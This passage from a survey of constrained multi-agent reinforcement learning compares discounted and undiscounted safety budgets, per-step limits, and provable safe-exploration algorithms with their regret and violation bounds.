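where cₜ is the cost at step t. Late violations then use up less of the budget than early ones. Suppose an episode has 80 steps, numbered from 0, and γ is 0.9, the settings that Aydeniz and colleagues used for the rovers. A collision at step 0 costs 1, at step 10 it costs 0.35, and at the last step it costs 0.0002. A team that collides at every step from step 22 onward has 58 collisions, but its discounted cost is

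0.9²² + 0.9²³ + … + 0.9⁷⁹ ≈ 0.98

This is less than the cost of a single collision at the start, so a team can meet a discounted budget by postponing collisions instead of preventing them.

The experiments probably didn't apply the budgets in this discounted form. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, yet the rover teams had budgets of 20 to 75. Patel and Truong also define a discounted budget, with γ = 0.96 and a limit of 25, which is the largest total possible under the same assumption, but they report undiscounted costs.

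Agents that discount future costs give less weight to violations far in the future, as with the collision penalty in *MAMPS*. This can affect learning even when the budget is undiscounted. SafeDiSTL avoids this problem in its budget by adding up costs without discounting.

A limit on every step removes the incentive to postpone violations, because an agent can't offset a bad step with good ones earlier or later. But it can also be too strict. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a drone that can safely use a lot of power for a short time, as long as it doesn't empty its battery. A limit on each step's energy use might forbid this, even though a limit on the whole flight's use would allow it.

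Limits on every step also don't prevent violations during learning unless the agent knows what is unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) presents a method for an agent that faces an adversary. The agent identifies states to avoid much as a shield does, but from estimated costs. It treats a state as unsafe only if even a favorable estimate of its cost is over the limit, so it may have to visit dangerous states before it learns to avoid them.

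### Learning without breaking the limit

An agent that knows a safe policy from the start can stay within a budget throughout learning. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) describes an early version of this approach. The agent follows the known policy until it has enough data to be sure that similar policies are safe too, then gradually tries better ones.

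Kitamura and colleagues extended the approach to problems with very many states. Before each episode, their algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates rewards optimistically, so that the agent explores, and safety pessimistically, so that uncertainty counts as danger.
2. It looks for a policy that meets the limit even under the pessimistic estimate, giving safety as little extra weight as possible.
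3. If it can't find one even with the highest weight allowed, it uses the known safe policy for that episode and learns from the result.

They proved that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses meets the limit, and that regret over K episodes grows only with about √K. The number of episodes in which the agent needs the safe policy is at most about

(d³H⁴/ξ²) × log(KH/δ)

Here d is the number of features that describe a situation, H is the number of steps per episode, ξ is the margin by which the safe policy meets the limit, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The bound grows only logarithmically with K, but it can be very large even when K is small. With d = 5, H = 10, ξ = 1 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the bound is 24 million for a run of a million episodes, so the agent could use the safe policy in every episode without exceeding it. For a billion episodes, the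 bound is 33 million, or about 3% of the run. Halving the margin ξ quadruples both bounds.

The proof assumes that:

- the agent knows a safe policy and its margin
- transitions, rewards and costs are linear in known features
- there is only one safety limit
- every episode starts in the same state.

The limit also applies to each policy's expected total in an episode, so a policy can meet it and still have a bad episode, as in the collision example. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* confirms that knowing a safe policy was still a standard assumption for this kind of guarantee in late 2026.

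A team with a central controller counts as a single agent, so the theorem covers it if it meets the other conditions. For agents with separate policies, the closest counterpart is an earlier result by Alatur and colleagues. The agents start from a joint policy known to be safe and take turns learning. While one agent explores, the others keep their policies fixed, so it faces a single-agent problem and can use a safe single-agent method. The team then adopts the change that brings the largest gain and repeats the process until no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy.

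This guarantee needs a stronger assumption than the single-agent theorem does. Each agent must be able to find a policy that keeps the team within the limit by some margin, whatever safe policies its teammates have reached. The proof also gives no logarithmic bound on how often the agents use their safe policies. The number of samples required grows with the tenth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by about a thousand.

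Taking turns also restricts what the team can discover. In the climbing game, a team that starts with both agents playing c would get stuck at 7, as Claus and Boutilier's learners did. The agents never try the joint switch that leads to 11, even if the penalty for a mismatch would fit within the safety budget.

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets two opponents learn at the same time in a zero-sum game with a shared limit. It bounds the total violation of that limit but doesn't prevent violations. The bound grows with the square root of the length of training, so in a run 100 times as long, it is 10 times as high in total and a tenth as high per episode. The paper leaves safe exploration in other kinds of constrained games to future work.
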